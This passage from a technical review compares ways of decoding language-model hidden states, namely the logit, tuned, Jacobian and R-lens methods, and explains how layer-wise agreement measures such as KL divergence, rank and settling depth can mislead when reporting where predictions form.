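*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the difference on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gives possible next words such as "been" and "not" in the middle layers, shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and reaches "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24. "Spiders" would be an odd word after "has", but the model needs to identify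 the animal before it can give the number of legs.

Researchers can restrict the average to t′ = t, which makes the lens more comparable with the final distribution at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues found fairly consistent results across their variants of the method. The reviewer reads the same experiments differently, arguing that variants limited to one position only slightly outperform the logit lens, so later tokens account for most of the full lens's advantage. If the reviewer is right, much of what the Jacobian lens adds concerns text after the next token, and comparing the lens with the next-token distribution will not measure that contribution.

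In the last few layers, the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses converge on the next-token prediction. Barez and colleagues put the useful range of the Jacobian lens in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. Its readings are noisy before that range and mostly repeat the model's output after it.

### Does the tuned lens skip ahead?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the model's answer and hide the intermediate steps. In one of their examples, the answer is the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. With layer depth scaled from 0 to 100, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

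They chose their six example prompts to illustrate such failures, so the examples don't show how common they are. Their quantitative comparison, which uses six sets of prompts, is better evidence. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that is not in the input and is not the predicted next token. Each decoder's score depends on how high it ranks that concept at any layer, and a decoder that always ranked it first would score 1.

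The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but substantial for translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing on the poetry and unnamed-concept sets, where the next token at the tested position was a line break or a full stop.

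The tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final distribution at every layer. A decoder that did this perfectly would fail this test, because it would never rank the intermediate concept first: the researchers excluded cases where that concept was the predicted token. The results are good evidence that the tuned lens is a poor tool for finding unstated steps, but they do not show that it predicts the output badly.

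The tuned lens came closest to the model's final distribution at every depth in the same study. The Jacobian lens matched it least closely, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to show what a hidden state could lead the model to say, so they do not consider this a defect. They also found that, on multi-step questions, removing a Jacobian-lens direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

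The tuned lens agrees most closely with the output, which follows almost directly from its formula. Setting A_l to the identity and b_l to zero gives the logit lens, and setting A_l to J_l and b_l to zero gives the Jacobian lens. Both are therefore special cases of the tuned lens, and training minimizes the tuned lens's average KL divergence from the output. If training succeeds and the test text resembles the training text, neither of the others can do better on average.

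An early "red" from the tuned lens can have several explanations. The model may already have computed the answer by layer 38. Or the hidden state may contain only "Mars", and the decoder's learned matrix performs the last step by converting it into "red". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the decoder may instead detect which kind of word will follow and output the most likely word of that kind, which for a colour might be "red". A similar question whose answer is an unusual colour would help to test this, since a guess based only on the type of word would usually be wrong.

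The learned constant has a large effect in the earliest layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing the constant made its readings almost the same as the logit lens's. This shows that the tuned lens improves on the logit lens in these layers by adding the same constant for every input. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens is ignoring the input there, which is a little too strong, because a near-identity matrix still passes the hidden state to the output head. The same effect may explain why Gupta and colleagues' trained decoder gave mostly very common tokens in early layers. If a decoder cannot extract anything specific from the hidden state, it can still lower its average KL divergence by making common tokens more likely.

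### Derivatives and regression

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's objective correlational and the Jacobian lens causal. A trained decoder can use any feature of the hidden state that helps predict the output, even one that later layers don't use. For example, a feature showing that the text is in French might help the decoder predict French words even if the model used a different feature to produce them. The derivative with respect to a feature that later layers don't use is zero, so the Jacobian lens would not use it.

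Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the two approaches are mathematically closer than this suggests. Suppose a function f maps a hidden state h to the average of the present and later final states. Linear regression finds the straight-line approximation with the smallest squared error, whose slope is

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If h follows a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma implies that this slope equals the average Jacobian of f exactly.

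The Gaussian assumption matters because without it, the average derivative and the regression slope can differ. For example, the function f(h) = h³ has the derivative 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If h is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 but the regression slope is 0.6.

Real hidden states are not Gaussian, and outlier dimensions are one sign of this. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the errors from non-Gaussian states and from approximating a curved function with a straight line both shrank towards the final layer. The larger errors in early layers could explain why the Jacobian lens is noisy there.

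The equality also assumes that the final state depends on only one hidden state, but in a transformer it depends on the states at other positions too. The Jacobian measures the effect of changing one hidden state while the others stay fixed. In a regression on that state alone, the others vary with it, so the fitted coefficients can include their effects. Causal and correlational decoders would therefore still be distinct even if all the hidden states were Gaussian.

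Averaging can hide effects that vary between contexts. If a direction makes "red" more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens doesn't detect it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) analyses which features remain detectable after averaging, considering the size of a feature's effect and how consistent that effect is across contexts and across distances between positions. The paper tests its predictions on a transformer and on a Bayes filter, an algorithm that infers hidden states from a sequence of observations.

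Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average, using the squared size of each Jacobian, which they call its energy. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the energy. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a nearby one, and others involved a few positions that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. Keeping only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the most energy significantly improved the recovery of intermediate concepts.

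They also report that the total energy falls with depth, but this is harder to interpret. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that one can rescale the hidden states at each layer and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing the function the network computes. This changes the size of the Jacobians, but the final normalisation keeps the decoded tokens the same. Because the residual stream tends to grow in norm with depth, part of the fall in energy may reflect only this change of scale. Comparisons within one layer do not have this problem.

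### Clearer readings from early layers

Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, suspected that the early noise comes from errors that build up as derivatives pass back through many layers. Their R-lens has the same form as the Jacobian lens but changes three rules for calculating the matrix:

- Normalisation: the R-lens treats the number that a normalisation layer divides by as a constant. Doubling the toy state (1, 2) leaves its normalised form at (0.63, 1.26), so the ordinary derivative in that direction is zero, although the result plainly depends on the state. With a constant divisor, doubling the state doubles the result.
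- Activation functions: many feed-forward blocks use SiLU, which multiplies a number x by a factor that itself depends on x. The R-lens treats that factor as a constant.
- Products: when two branches multiply, as in 3 × 4 = 12, multiplying each branch's value by its derivative credits 12 to both, or 24 in total. The R-lens gives each branch half, so the total is 12.

None of these changes affects the model's own output. Because of them, however, the matrix is no longer the average derivative of the model's real computation. The R-lens therefore loses part of the Jacobian lens's exact meaning and has to be justified by how well it works.

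Blank and colleagues tested whether a known intermediate concept appeared in the decoder's top ten tokens. The R-lens did better than the Jacobian lens on every model except the smallest in each of the two types tested. The gain was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. That model has parallel residual streams, so the researchers also had to hold constant the coefficients that mix the streams.

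Some of the differences were large. At "Jordan", in a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the Jacobian lens only at layer 20. At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens at layer 14. Blank and colleagues conclude that early layers contain concepts the model could put into words. These examples support that, but they also mean that the layer at which a concept first appears depends on how one calculates the derivatives.

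*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the R-lens changes which directions stand out without adding new vocabulary. Both lenses can therefore identify only single-token concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that "blackmail" appeared only as the fragment "black". They propose a template lens for longer words, which uses the average hidden state just before a given word would appear, but say it shares some of the tuned lens's problems.

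*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the J++-lens, which combines the R-lens approach with some training. It divides hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and adds the averages using learned weights. The weights are trained so that the lens reveals the intermediate steps of questions with known answers. It should therefore find more intermediate steps by design, just as the tuned lens agrees more with the output.

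### Choosing a decoder

The tuned lens is the natural choice for finding out how early one can predict the model's output from its hidden states. The Jacobian lens and its variants are better suited to finding concepts that the model may use to reach an answer, although the logit lens often captures much of the same content in later layers and needs no fitting.

High agreement from a tuned lens needs to be compared with a baseline, because training raises agreement even when a layer contains little specific information. One useful baseline is a decoder that gives the same distribution at every position, fitted to match the model's average output. Only agreement above this baseline is evidence about the layer. For example, if the model's top token were a comma at 5 per cent of positions, a decoder that always predicted a comma would match it 5 per cent of the time without using the hidden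 state.

The Jacobian lens averages over ordinary text, and the reviewer Anthropic invited expects this to give noisy directions that miss some concepts and produce false positives. Its value on small models is also less certain, since *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to replicate the method. But because nobody trains the lens to produce readable tokens, its failures may reveal something about the model itself. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses these failures to study models that run the same layers repeatedly.

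| Decoder | What one fits | Cost | What agreement with the final output means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | No fitting | The model's output head can already decode the final prediction from this layer |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a constant for each layer, trained to match the final distribution | About 65.5 million tokens of training; under an hour on eight A40 GPUs | An affine map can predict the output from this layer, though the model may not have computed it yet |
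| Jacobian lens | A matrix for each layer, averaged from the model's derivatives | For each prompt, one forward pass and one backward pass per component of the residual stream; 1,000 prompts by default | The hidden state tends to promote the predicted token now or later; low agreement need not be an error |

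## Measuring how close each layer is to the final output

Decoding every hidden state gives a token distribution for each layer. Several common measures give a single number for how far each distribution is from the model's final output, and they can disagree about the same prediction trajectory.

Suppose a model has five layers and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. At one position, the fifth layer produces the final distribution, which gives these tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the predictions decoded from the first four layers, with entropies and divergences in bits.

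| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Top-1 token | B | A | B | A | A |
| Rank of A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | −0.92 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| Top-2 overlap with final | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
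| Entropy | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| KL(final‖layer) | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0 |
| KL(layer‖final) | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |

In a grid of layers against positions, this trajectory fills one column. Each cell has room for little more than a token and a colour. *PatchLens* lists probability, rank and entropy as the usual choices for the colour. The original grids in *interpreting GPT* instead used the top token's logit, which is hard to compare between layers because adding the same constant to every logit changes the colour but not the probabilities. A better default is to print the top-1 token, outline it where it matches the final top-1 token, and colour the cell by KL(final‖layer). A reader can then see where the top-1 token changes and whether much probability shifted at the same time.

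### What each measure hides

Top-1 match is the easiest measure to understand. Layers 2 and 4 match the output, and layers 1 and 3 do not. But top-1 match gives layers 2 and 4 the same score, although A has a probability of 0.45 in one and 0.6 in the other. It also gives layer 1, where A comes last, the same score as layer 3, where A is second.

The rank of the final top-1 token separates layers 1 and 3 in the example. Rank is most useful in early layers, where the eventual answer may have risen from 20,000th place to 50th without yet being first. In *interpreting GPT*, for example, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, and the word ranked poorly until the last layers. Rank doesn't measure confidence, and average ranks are hard to interpret because one position with a rank of 20,000 outweighs thousands of positions with a rank of 1. A median avoids this problem.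 Some studies use rank to define a looser match, such as the top-three rule in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*. Every layer in the example would pass that rule because the vocabulary has only three tokens.

The probability of A rises from 0.2 to 0.45, falls to 0.3 at layer 3, and rises to 0.6 at layer 4. The drop is easy to see, but a higher probability does not always mean closer agreement with the final output. A layer that gave A 0.95 would be further from the final 0.7 than layer 4 is.

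The logit difference between two chosen candidates is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At layer 4, it is ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. The measure suits questions with two competing answers, such as "Mary" and "John", and it stays informative when both probabilities are tiny. However, it doesn't show how probable the other tokens are. A layer that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97 would have the same logit difference as layer 4.

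Top-k overlap is the share of the k most probable tokens that a layer has in common with the output. In the example, top-2 overlap is complete from layer 2 onward, because swapping A and B does not change which two tokens are on the list. Overlap is also harder to interpret when the vocabulary is small, because more of it can occur by chance. Two random lists of five tokens would share a quarter of their entries on average if the vocabulary had 20 tokens, but would almost never share any if it had 128,000. For this reason, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) used k = 1 in *From Words to Amino Acids*, which studied protein models whose tokens are essentially the 20 standard amino acids.

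Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, without comparing it to the final output. Layers 3 and 4 both have an entropy of 1.30 bits, but the top-1 token is B in one and A in the other. A layer can therefore have low entropy and still have a different top-1 token from the final output. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* found that entropy typically dropped in the middle of the network, before the top-1 token had settled, so falling entropy is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement.

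### KL divergence in both directions

KL divergence uses the whole distribution. KL(final‖layer) averages the log ratio of final to layer probability, weighting each token by its final probability. For layer 1, the three terms are

0.7 log₂(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) = 1.265 − 0.264 − 0.158 = 0.84 bits

KL(final‖layer) penalises a layer for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely in the final output. KL(layer‖final) weights each token by the layer's probability instead of the final probability, so it penalises a layer for giving too much probability to tokens that are unlikely in the final output.

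The two directions of KL divergence give similar values for the four layers in the table, but they differ more for an overconfident layer. Suppose a layer gave token A a probability of 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each. KL(final‖layer) would be 0.86 bits, slightly higher than for layer 1, whose top token is wrong. KL(layer‖final) would be 0.40 bits, about half of layer 1's 0.77. Which of two layers is closer to the final output can therefore depend on the direction used.

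KL(final‖layer) is the natural default for this comparison because it treats the model's final output as the reference. The tuned lens is trained to minimise this same quantity, so it has an advantage on this measure.

Neither direction shows which tokens account for the difference, and both are sensitive to very small probabilities. If a layer gave C a probability of exactly zero, KL(final‖layer) would be infinite. Full distributions for 100 positions in the 48-layer GPT-2 come to 241 million numbers, so to save disk space, *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* keeps only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer and position. A token on the final list may then be missing from a layer's list, and it has to be assigned an artificial minimum probability there. For a token with a final probability of 0.1, a minimum of one in a million adds 1.7 bits to the divergence,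 while a minimum of one in ten billion adds 3.0.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values. It takes the average of the two distributions, m, and calculates

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Swapping p and q doesn't change the result, which *Beyond Entropy* (2026) notes is always between 0 and log 2. The upper limit is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats if natural logarithms are used. This limit makes averages more stable but compresses large differences, so two layers that are both far from the output can receive almost the same score.

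*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) provides reference points for judging whether a divergence is large. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text between a fine-tuned model and its base, and 2.2 between models of different types. Between adjacent layers of the same model, decoded with the logit lens, the median was 3.0, with a standard deviation of 13. Moving one layer therefore typically changed the decoded distribution more than switching to a different type of model did. Part of this may be because the logit lens decodes early layers inaccurately. If a token is four bytes long, 3.0 bits per byte is 12 bits per token.

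### Why KL is not a distance

*interpreting GPT* originally claimed that GPT-2 discards its input immediately. The claim was based on KL(final‖layer), which was very large for the input embedding, far smaller after one layer, and then declined smoothly.

A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Most layers might therefore be close to both the input and the output. Gurkenglas suggested measuring from the input instead.

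The same problem appears in the three-token example. Suppose the input token at this position is C, and its embedding decodes to probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998 for A, B and C. KL(final‖input) is 7.8 bits, because the embedding gives almost no probability to A or B. After layer 1 the divergence is 0.84 bits, so about nine tenths of the apparent progress toward the output happens in that one layer.

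The same step looks much smaller when measured from the input. KL(input‖layer 1) is 1.7 bits and KL(input‖final) is 3.3 bits, so the first layer accounts for about half of the total. These values also violate the triangle inequality. KL(final‖layer 1) plus KL(layer 1‖input) is 0.84 + 5.49, or 6.3 bits, which is less than the 7.8 bits of KL(final‖input).

The embedding decodes to near-certainty about one token, so KL(input‖layer) is roughly −log₂ of the probability that the layer gives to the input token. It measures how much of the input token can still be decoded from the layer. In nostalgebraist's added plots, where the first jump was smaller, this measure never reached 30, the top of the colour scale. The values measured from the output had gone well above 30, but the original plots hid this by giving everything above 30 the same colour.

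Much of the apparent leap therefore came from the choice of reference. KL divergence can still show whether layer 4 is closer to the output than layer 3, because both are compared with the same reference. But these values should not be added together or treated as steps along a path.

### First match and prediction depth

Researchers often want one number per position, the layer at which the prediction arrives. Write top(l) for the top-1 token after l layers and L for the last layer. Two definitions are possible:

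first-match layer = the smallest l with top(l) = top(L)

prediction depth = the smallest l with top(l′) = top(L) for every l′ from l to L

In the example, A first leads at layer 2, falls behind B at layer 3, and leads from layer 4 onward, so the first-match layer is 2 and the prediction depth is 4. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* uses the stricter definition under the name "settling layer".

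First match tends to be too early, because a layer can match the output by accident. If a decoder gave common tokens in ten early layers, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of matching the output, at least one would match at about 40 per cent of positions. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true figure would be lower, but first match would still be biased towards early layers. Prediction depth tends to be too late, because one misread layer near the end moves it to the following layer, even if the top-1 token matched the output in all the layers before.

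If the two numbers are equal, the prediction stayed at its final value once it first appeared. If they differ, the decoded top-1 token changed at least twice after the first match. Reporting both takes no extra computation, and the number of changes along the trajectory (three here) adds further detail.

Both numbers also depend on which layers one decodes. *interpreting GPT* shows only every other layer to keep its plots small. In the example, someone who decoded only layers 2 and 4 would see A both times and conclude that the prediction had settled by layer 2. Decoding only layers 1 and 3 would make B appear to lead until the end.

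### Settling by threshold

One can also define settling as the point where the divergence between a layer's distribution and the final one becomes small enough. Unlike a definition based on the top-1 token, this takes confidence into account, but it requires choosing a threshold.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats a token as settled once its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the output is at most 0.5. The unit must be bits, since the paper also tries 0.75, which is above the maximum possible divergence in nats. The rule is lenient because it uses the smallest divergence up to each layer, although the paper gives this as the reason for calling it strict. Once one layer has passed the threshold, the running minimum stays at or below it whatever later layers do, so the rule is a form of first match.

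In the example, the layer at which the prediction settles depends on the rule, even with the same threshold of 0.5 bits. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the prediction settles at layer 1, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.19 even though A is the least probable token. With KL(final‖layer) in place of Jensen–Shannon divergence, the prediction settles at layer 2. If the KL divergence must also stay below 0.5, the prediction settles at layer 4, because the divergence rises to 0.54 at layer 3.

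The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of tokens that settle only in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers and correlated it with how often gpt-oss-120b solved competition mathematics problems. On the AIME 2025 problems, the correlation was 0.869 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with KL(final‖layer). On a second competition, HMMT 2025, the correlations were 0.895 and 0.409, respectively. Each correlation comes from only five groups of answers, so large differences between them are less surprising than they look.

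Chen and colleagues suggest that KL becomes artificially small when early layers spread their probability over many tokens. That does not fit the direction they used, KL(final‖layer). If the model were certain of its output, a layer that spread its probability evenly over gpt-oss's 201,088 tokens would have a KL of 17.6 bits. They also appear to have used the same 0.5-bit threshold for both measures, which is much stricter for KL because KL has no upper limit. The change of sign may therefore be due as much to the threshold as to the measure.

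Relative thresholds can also give inconsistent results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) places the transition where KL divergence falls below half of its maximum, or where top-5 overlap first exceeds 0.3. For a 28-layer model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the KL rule gave layer 1 and the overlap rule gave layer 23. On two other sets of problems, the KL rule gave layers 20 and 24 for the same model. A spike in KL divergence at the earliest layer could explain the layer 1 result, since a higher maximum raises the threshold that later layers must fall below. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are somewhat unstable.

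The shape of the whole curve is more reliable evidence than any single crossing point, especially when two measures agree. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) plotted KL divergence and top-5 overlap for Llama 3.1 70B and found that both began to change sharply at about the same layer, though it used only ten GSM8K problems. In many of Siji and colleagues' protein models, by contrast, top-1 agreement was already fairly high in early layers and stayed steady, while KL divergence fell clearly only later. This means the top token often matched the final output long before its probability did.

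### Averages over positions

Average agreement with the final output can change little between two layers even when many individual predictions change. Suppose top-1 agreement rises from 60 to 62 per cent of positions. The later layer may have gained matches at 2 per cent of positions and lost none, or gained them at 22 per cent and lost them at 20 per cent. Counting gains and losses separately distinguishes these cases.

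Averaging distributions across positions before computing the KL divergence can hide disagreement at individual positions. Suppose the model's final distributions at two positions are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and a layer swaps them. KL(final‖layer) is 0.90 bits at each position, but the layer's average distribution and the model's are both (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), so the KL divergence between the averages is zero. The bias figures in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* come from averaging first, so they do not measure whether a layer agrees with the output at individual positions.

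Skewed values can also make an average misleading. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* reports both the mean and the median settling depth, and in five of six models a minority of tokens that settle early pulls the mean below the median. The same token can behave differently in different places. In one passage in *interpreting GPT*, three commas had very different trajectories, which even an average over commas alone would have hidden.

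### Near-ties, split words and spelling variants

Top-1 measures are fragile when two tokens have almost the same probability. If the final distribution is (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) and a layer gives (0.40, 0.41, 0.19), the top-1 tokens differ but KL(final‖layer) is only 0.0004 bits. A late flip of this kind is only a small change in the prediction. Reporting the margin between the top two tokens, or repeating the analysis without small-margin positions, shows how many flips are this small.

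Exact ties can occur too, because many models compute in low precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125. Two logits in that range can round to the same value even if one token should be up to 13 per cent more probable than the other. The software then breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule, often the token's position in the vocabulary. Computing the logits in higher precision removes most of these ties.

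Words split into several tokens cause a different problem, because a layer's distribution covers only the next token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. *PatchLens* describes a workshop in which a participant gave a smaller Llama model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". A match on "co" would not prove that a layer was predicting "copilot", since many other words begin the same way.

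A whole word can be scored by appending its pieces to the text one at a time and multiplying the probabilities the layer gives them. A word whose four pieces have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 scores about 0.36. Many studies use only single-token answers, which is simpler but favours common words.

A word's probability is split among its variant tokens. A layer might give " Paris" 0.35, " Rome" with a leading space 0.30 and "Rome" without one 0.25. Its top-1 token is " Paris", although the two Rome tokens total 0.55. Vocabularies contain many such variants. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* linked tokens with similar input embeddings in six models, and 26 to 42 per cent of the links joined tokens that differed only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces.

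Adding up the probabilities of such variants fixes the Rome example but can hide real differences, such as the one between "Polish" and "polish". Synonyms are even harder to group, because whether "enormous" and "massive" count as the same answer is a matter of judgement. One should therefore choose the groups before looking at the results and also report the ungrouped figures.

### Models of different depth

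Most comparisons divide the layer number by the total number of layers, because layer 23 is near the end of a 28-layer model but only about a third of the way through a 64-layer one. Csordás and colleagues found some support for this when they trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best.

How depth is measured still affects the comparison between models. Under Hu and colleagues' overlap rule, the transition on a set of everyday-language questions came at layer 23 in a 28-layer Qwen model and at layer 61 in a 64-layer one. This was 38 layers later in the larger model, but only 0.11 later as a share of total depth. Because layers are numbered from zero, four layers remained after the transition in the smaller model and two in the larger one.

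Papers also differ in how they calculate depth as a fraction. Hu and colleagues divide the number of completed layers by the total, whereas *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* numbers layers from zero and divides the layer number by the total minus one. The prediction depth in the five-layer example is 0.8 by the first formula and 0.75 by the second. In a model with 60 layers, the difference is negligible.

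Thresholds can also undermine comparisons between models. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) chooses its settling threshold separately for each architecture. This can correct for decoders that work better on some models than on others, but differences in settling depth may then come from the thresholds.

Comparing shares of late-settling tokens can mislead even within a single model. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at its low, medium and high reasoning settings, which differ only in the instructions given to the model. At each setting, answers with more late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate. But the high setting was the most accurate and had the smallest share of these tokens. They attribute the smaller share to longer answers, which would lower it only if the additional tokens mostly settled early. They warn that the measure may not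 be comparable between models or settings.

### Scoring only correct answers

Many studies, like Gupta and colleagues' factual recall tests, keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This makes the results easier to interpret but removes every case where a late layer replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and late layers change the leading token in 5 of those 60 cases and in 20 of the other 40. The rate of late changes is 25 per cent over all questions but about 8 per cent among those answered correctly. A study that used only correct answers would greatly underestimate how often late layers change the leading token. Measuring agreement with the model's own output does not require this restriction, because that output is available for wrong answers too.

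### A checklist for reporting

A report of a layer-by-layer comparison should state:

- the model, the texts, the number of positions and how the researchers chose them
- the decoder, whether it includes the final normalisation, and what data it was fitted on, if any
- whether the target is the final distribution, its top-1 token, the sampled token or the true next token
- the formula of each measure, with the direction of any KL divergence, its unit, and the treatment of tokens missing from shortened lists
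- whether "settled" means the first match or the start of lasting agreement, and how the researchers chose any threshold
- which layers they decoded, how they numbered them and how many the model has
- how they handled near-ties, split words and spelling variants
- which cases they left out, and the result with those cases included
- the spread over positions as well as the average, with gains and losses of agreement counted separately
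- the score of a baseline that ignores the hidden state

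## Where predictions form in ordinary text

When a language model continues ordinary text, its top-1 prediction usually settles in the second half of the network, and in some models often at the last layer. Common words such as "the" tend to settle earlier than nouns and verbs. The early layers are harder to interpret, because when a decoder can extract little from a hidden state, it may output a common word regardless of what the model is computing.

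### Saturation events

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, say a saturation event occurs when the token the model will finally predict first ranks at the top and then stays there through the last layer. The layer where this happens is the prediction depth. They counted these events for 10,000 examples from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in two models: a 24-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model whose tokens are whole words.

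In GPT-2, 34 per cent of the predictions settled only at the last layer, and 58 per cent in the last three. Only 12 per cent settled in the first half of the network. WikiLM's predictions were more spread out, with 29 per cent settling in the first four layers and 15 per cent at the last. The median prediction depth was layer 22 of 24 in GPT-2 and layer 12 of 16 in WikiLM.

The paper suggests that early settling is rarer in GPT-2 because it spreads the work over more layers. Another possible reason is that WikiLM was trained on WikiText-103, so the test passages were of a familiar kind and probably easier to predict. The decoding formula may also contribute, because it omits GPT-2's final normalisation, whose learned scale can change the top token, while WikiLM has no normalisation at that point. Geva and colleagues tested the effect of normalisation on the model's weight vectors, but not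 on its hidden states. The top 30 tokens decoded with and without it overlapped by 64.5 per cent on average.

They also examined how a token reaches first place. The output of a feed-forward block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of its second matrix, with weights that depend on the input:

FeedForward(h) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …

Leaving normalisation aside, each term changes the logit of token w by m_i (e_w · v_i), where e_w is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. The researchers looked at the ten largest terms in each layer. When a token in GPT-2 became the top prediction and stayed there, the strongest of the ten raised its logit by 8.5 on average, and the mean effect of all ten was 1.3. When a top token lost its place, their mean effect on its logit was only 0.1. Top tokens therefore usually lost their place because the block raised the logits of other tokens rather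 than lowering the top token's logit. In the last two layers, however, some terms strongly lowered the top token's logit.

### Second place and below

Sampling text from a model uses more than the top-1 token, so it also matters when the lower ranks settle. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the definition of settling to these ranks. The second rank settles at the layer after which the same token stays in second place, and likewise for the third, fourth and fifth. They applied the logit lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 on 60,000 tokens of news text and found that the ranks tend to settle in order, starting with the first.

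The tendency is weak. The paper scores each position from −1 to 1 by comparing every pair of ranks, counting ties as errors. GPT-2 averaged 0.187, which means about 59 per cent of pairs were in the right order. None of 1,000 random reorderings scored as high, so chance is not a good explanation, but the paper overstates the result by calling it moderate agreement. The sample includes only positions where the top-1 token settled within the first 85 per cent of layers. In the smaller GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, the same condition would have excluded 64 per cent of positions.

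Lioubashevski and colleagues explain the order in which the top tokens settle as a series of separate tasks, in which the model picks the top-ranked token and then switches to picking the second. A classifier could tell from a hidden state which rank the model was supposedly working on with 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The researchers also copied hidden states between positions that ended with the same top-1 token. If that token had already settled in the copied state, it usually settled at once in the new position.

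A simpler explanation may be enough. If the gaps between logits are usually widest at the top and the updates have less and less effect, the ranks will tend to settle in order without any switching. For example, if the four highest logits at a late layer are 9.0, 7.5, 7.0 and 6.8, an update that changes each of them by at most 0.2 could swap the third and fourth tokens, but no others. Under this explanation, the classifier might be detecting how far ahead the leading tokens are, and the copied state would settle the prediction because its top-1 token was already the right one.

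A GPT-2 with random weights showed the same tendency, with a score of 0.082. Lioubashevski and colleagues take this to mean the order is intrinsic to the architecture. But a network with random weights has learned no tasks, so the result fits the simpler explanation at least as well. Csordás and colleagues point out that in an untrained transformer each block adds a vector of about the same expected length to a growing stream, so later updates change the stream's direction less.

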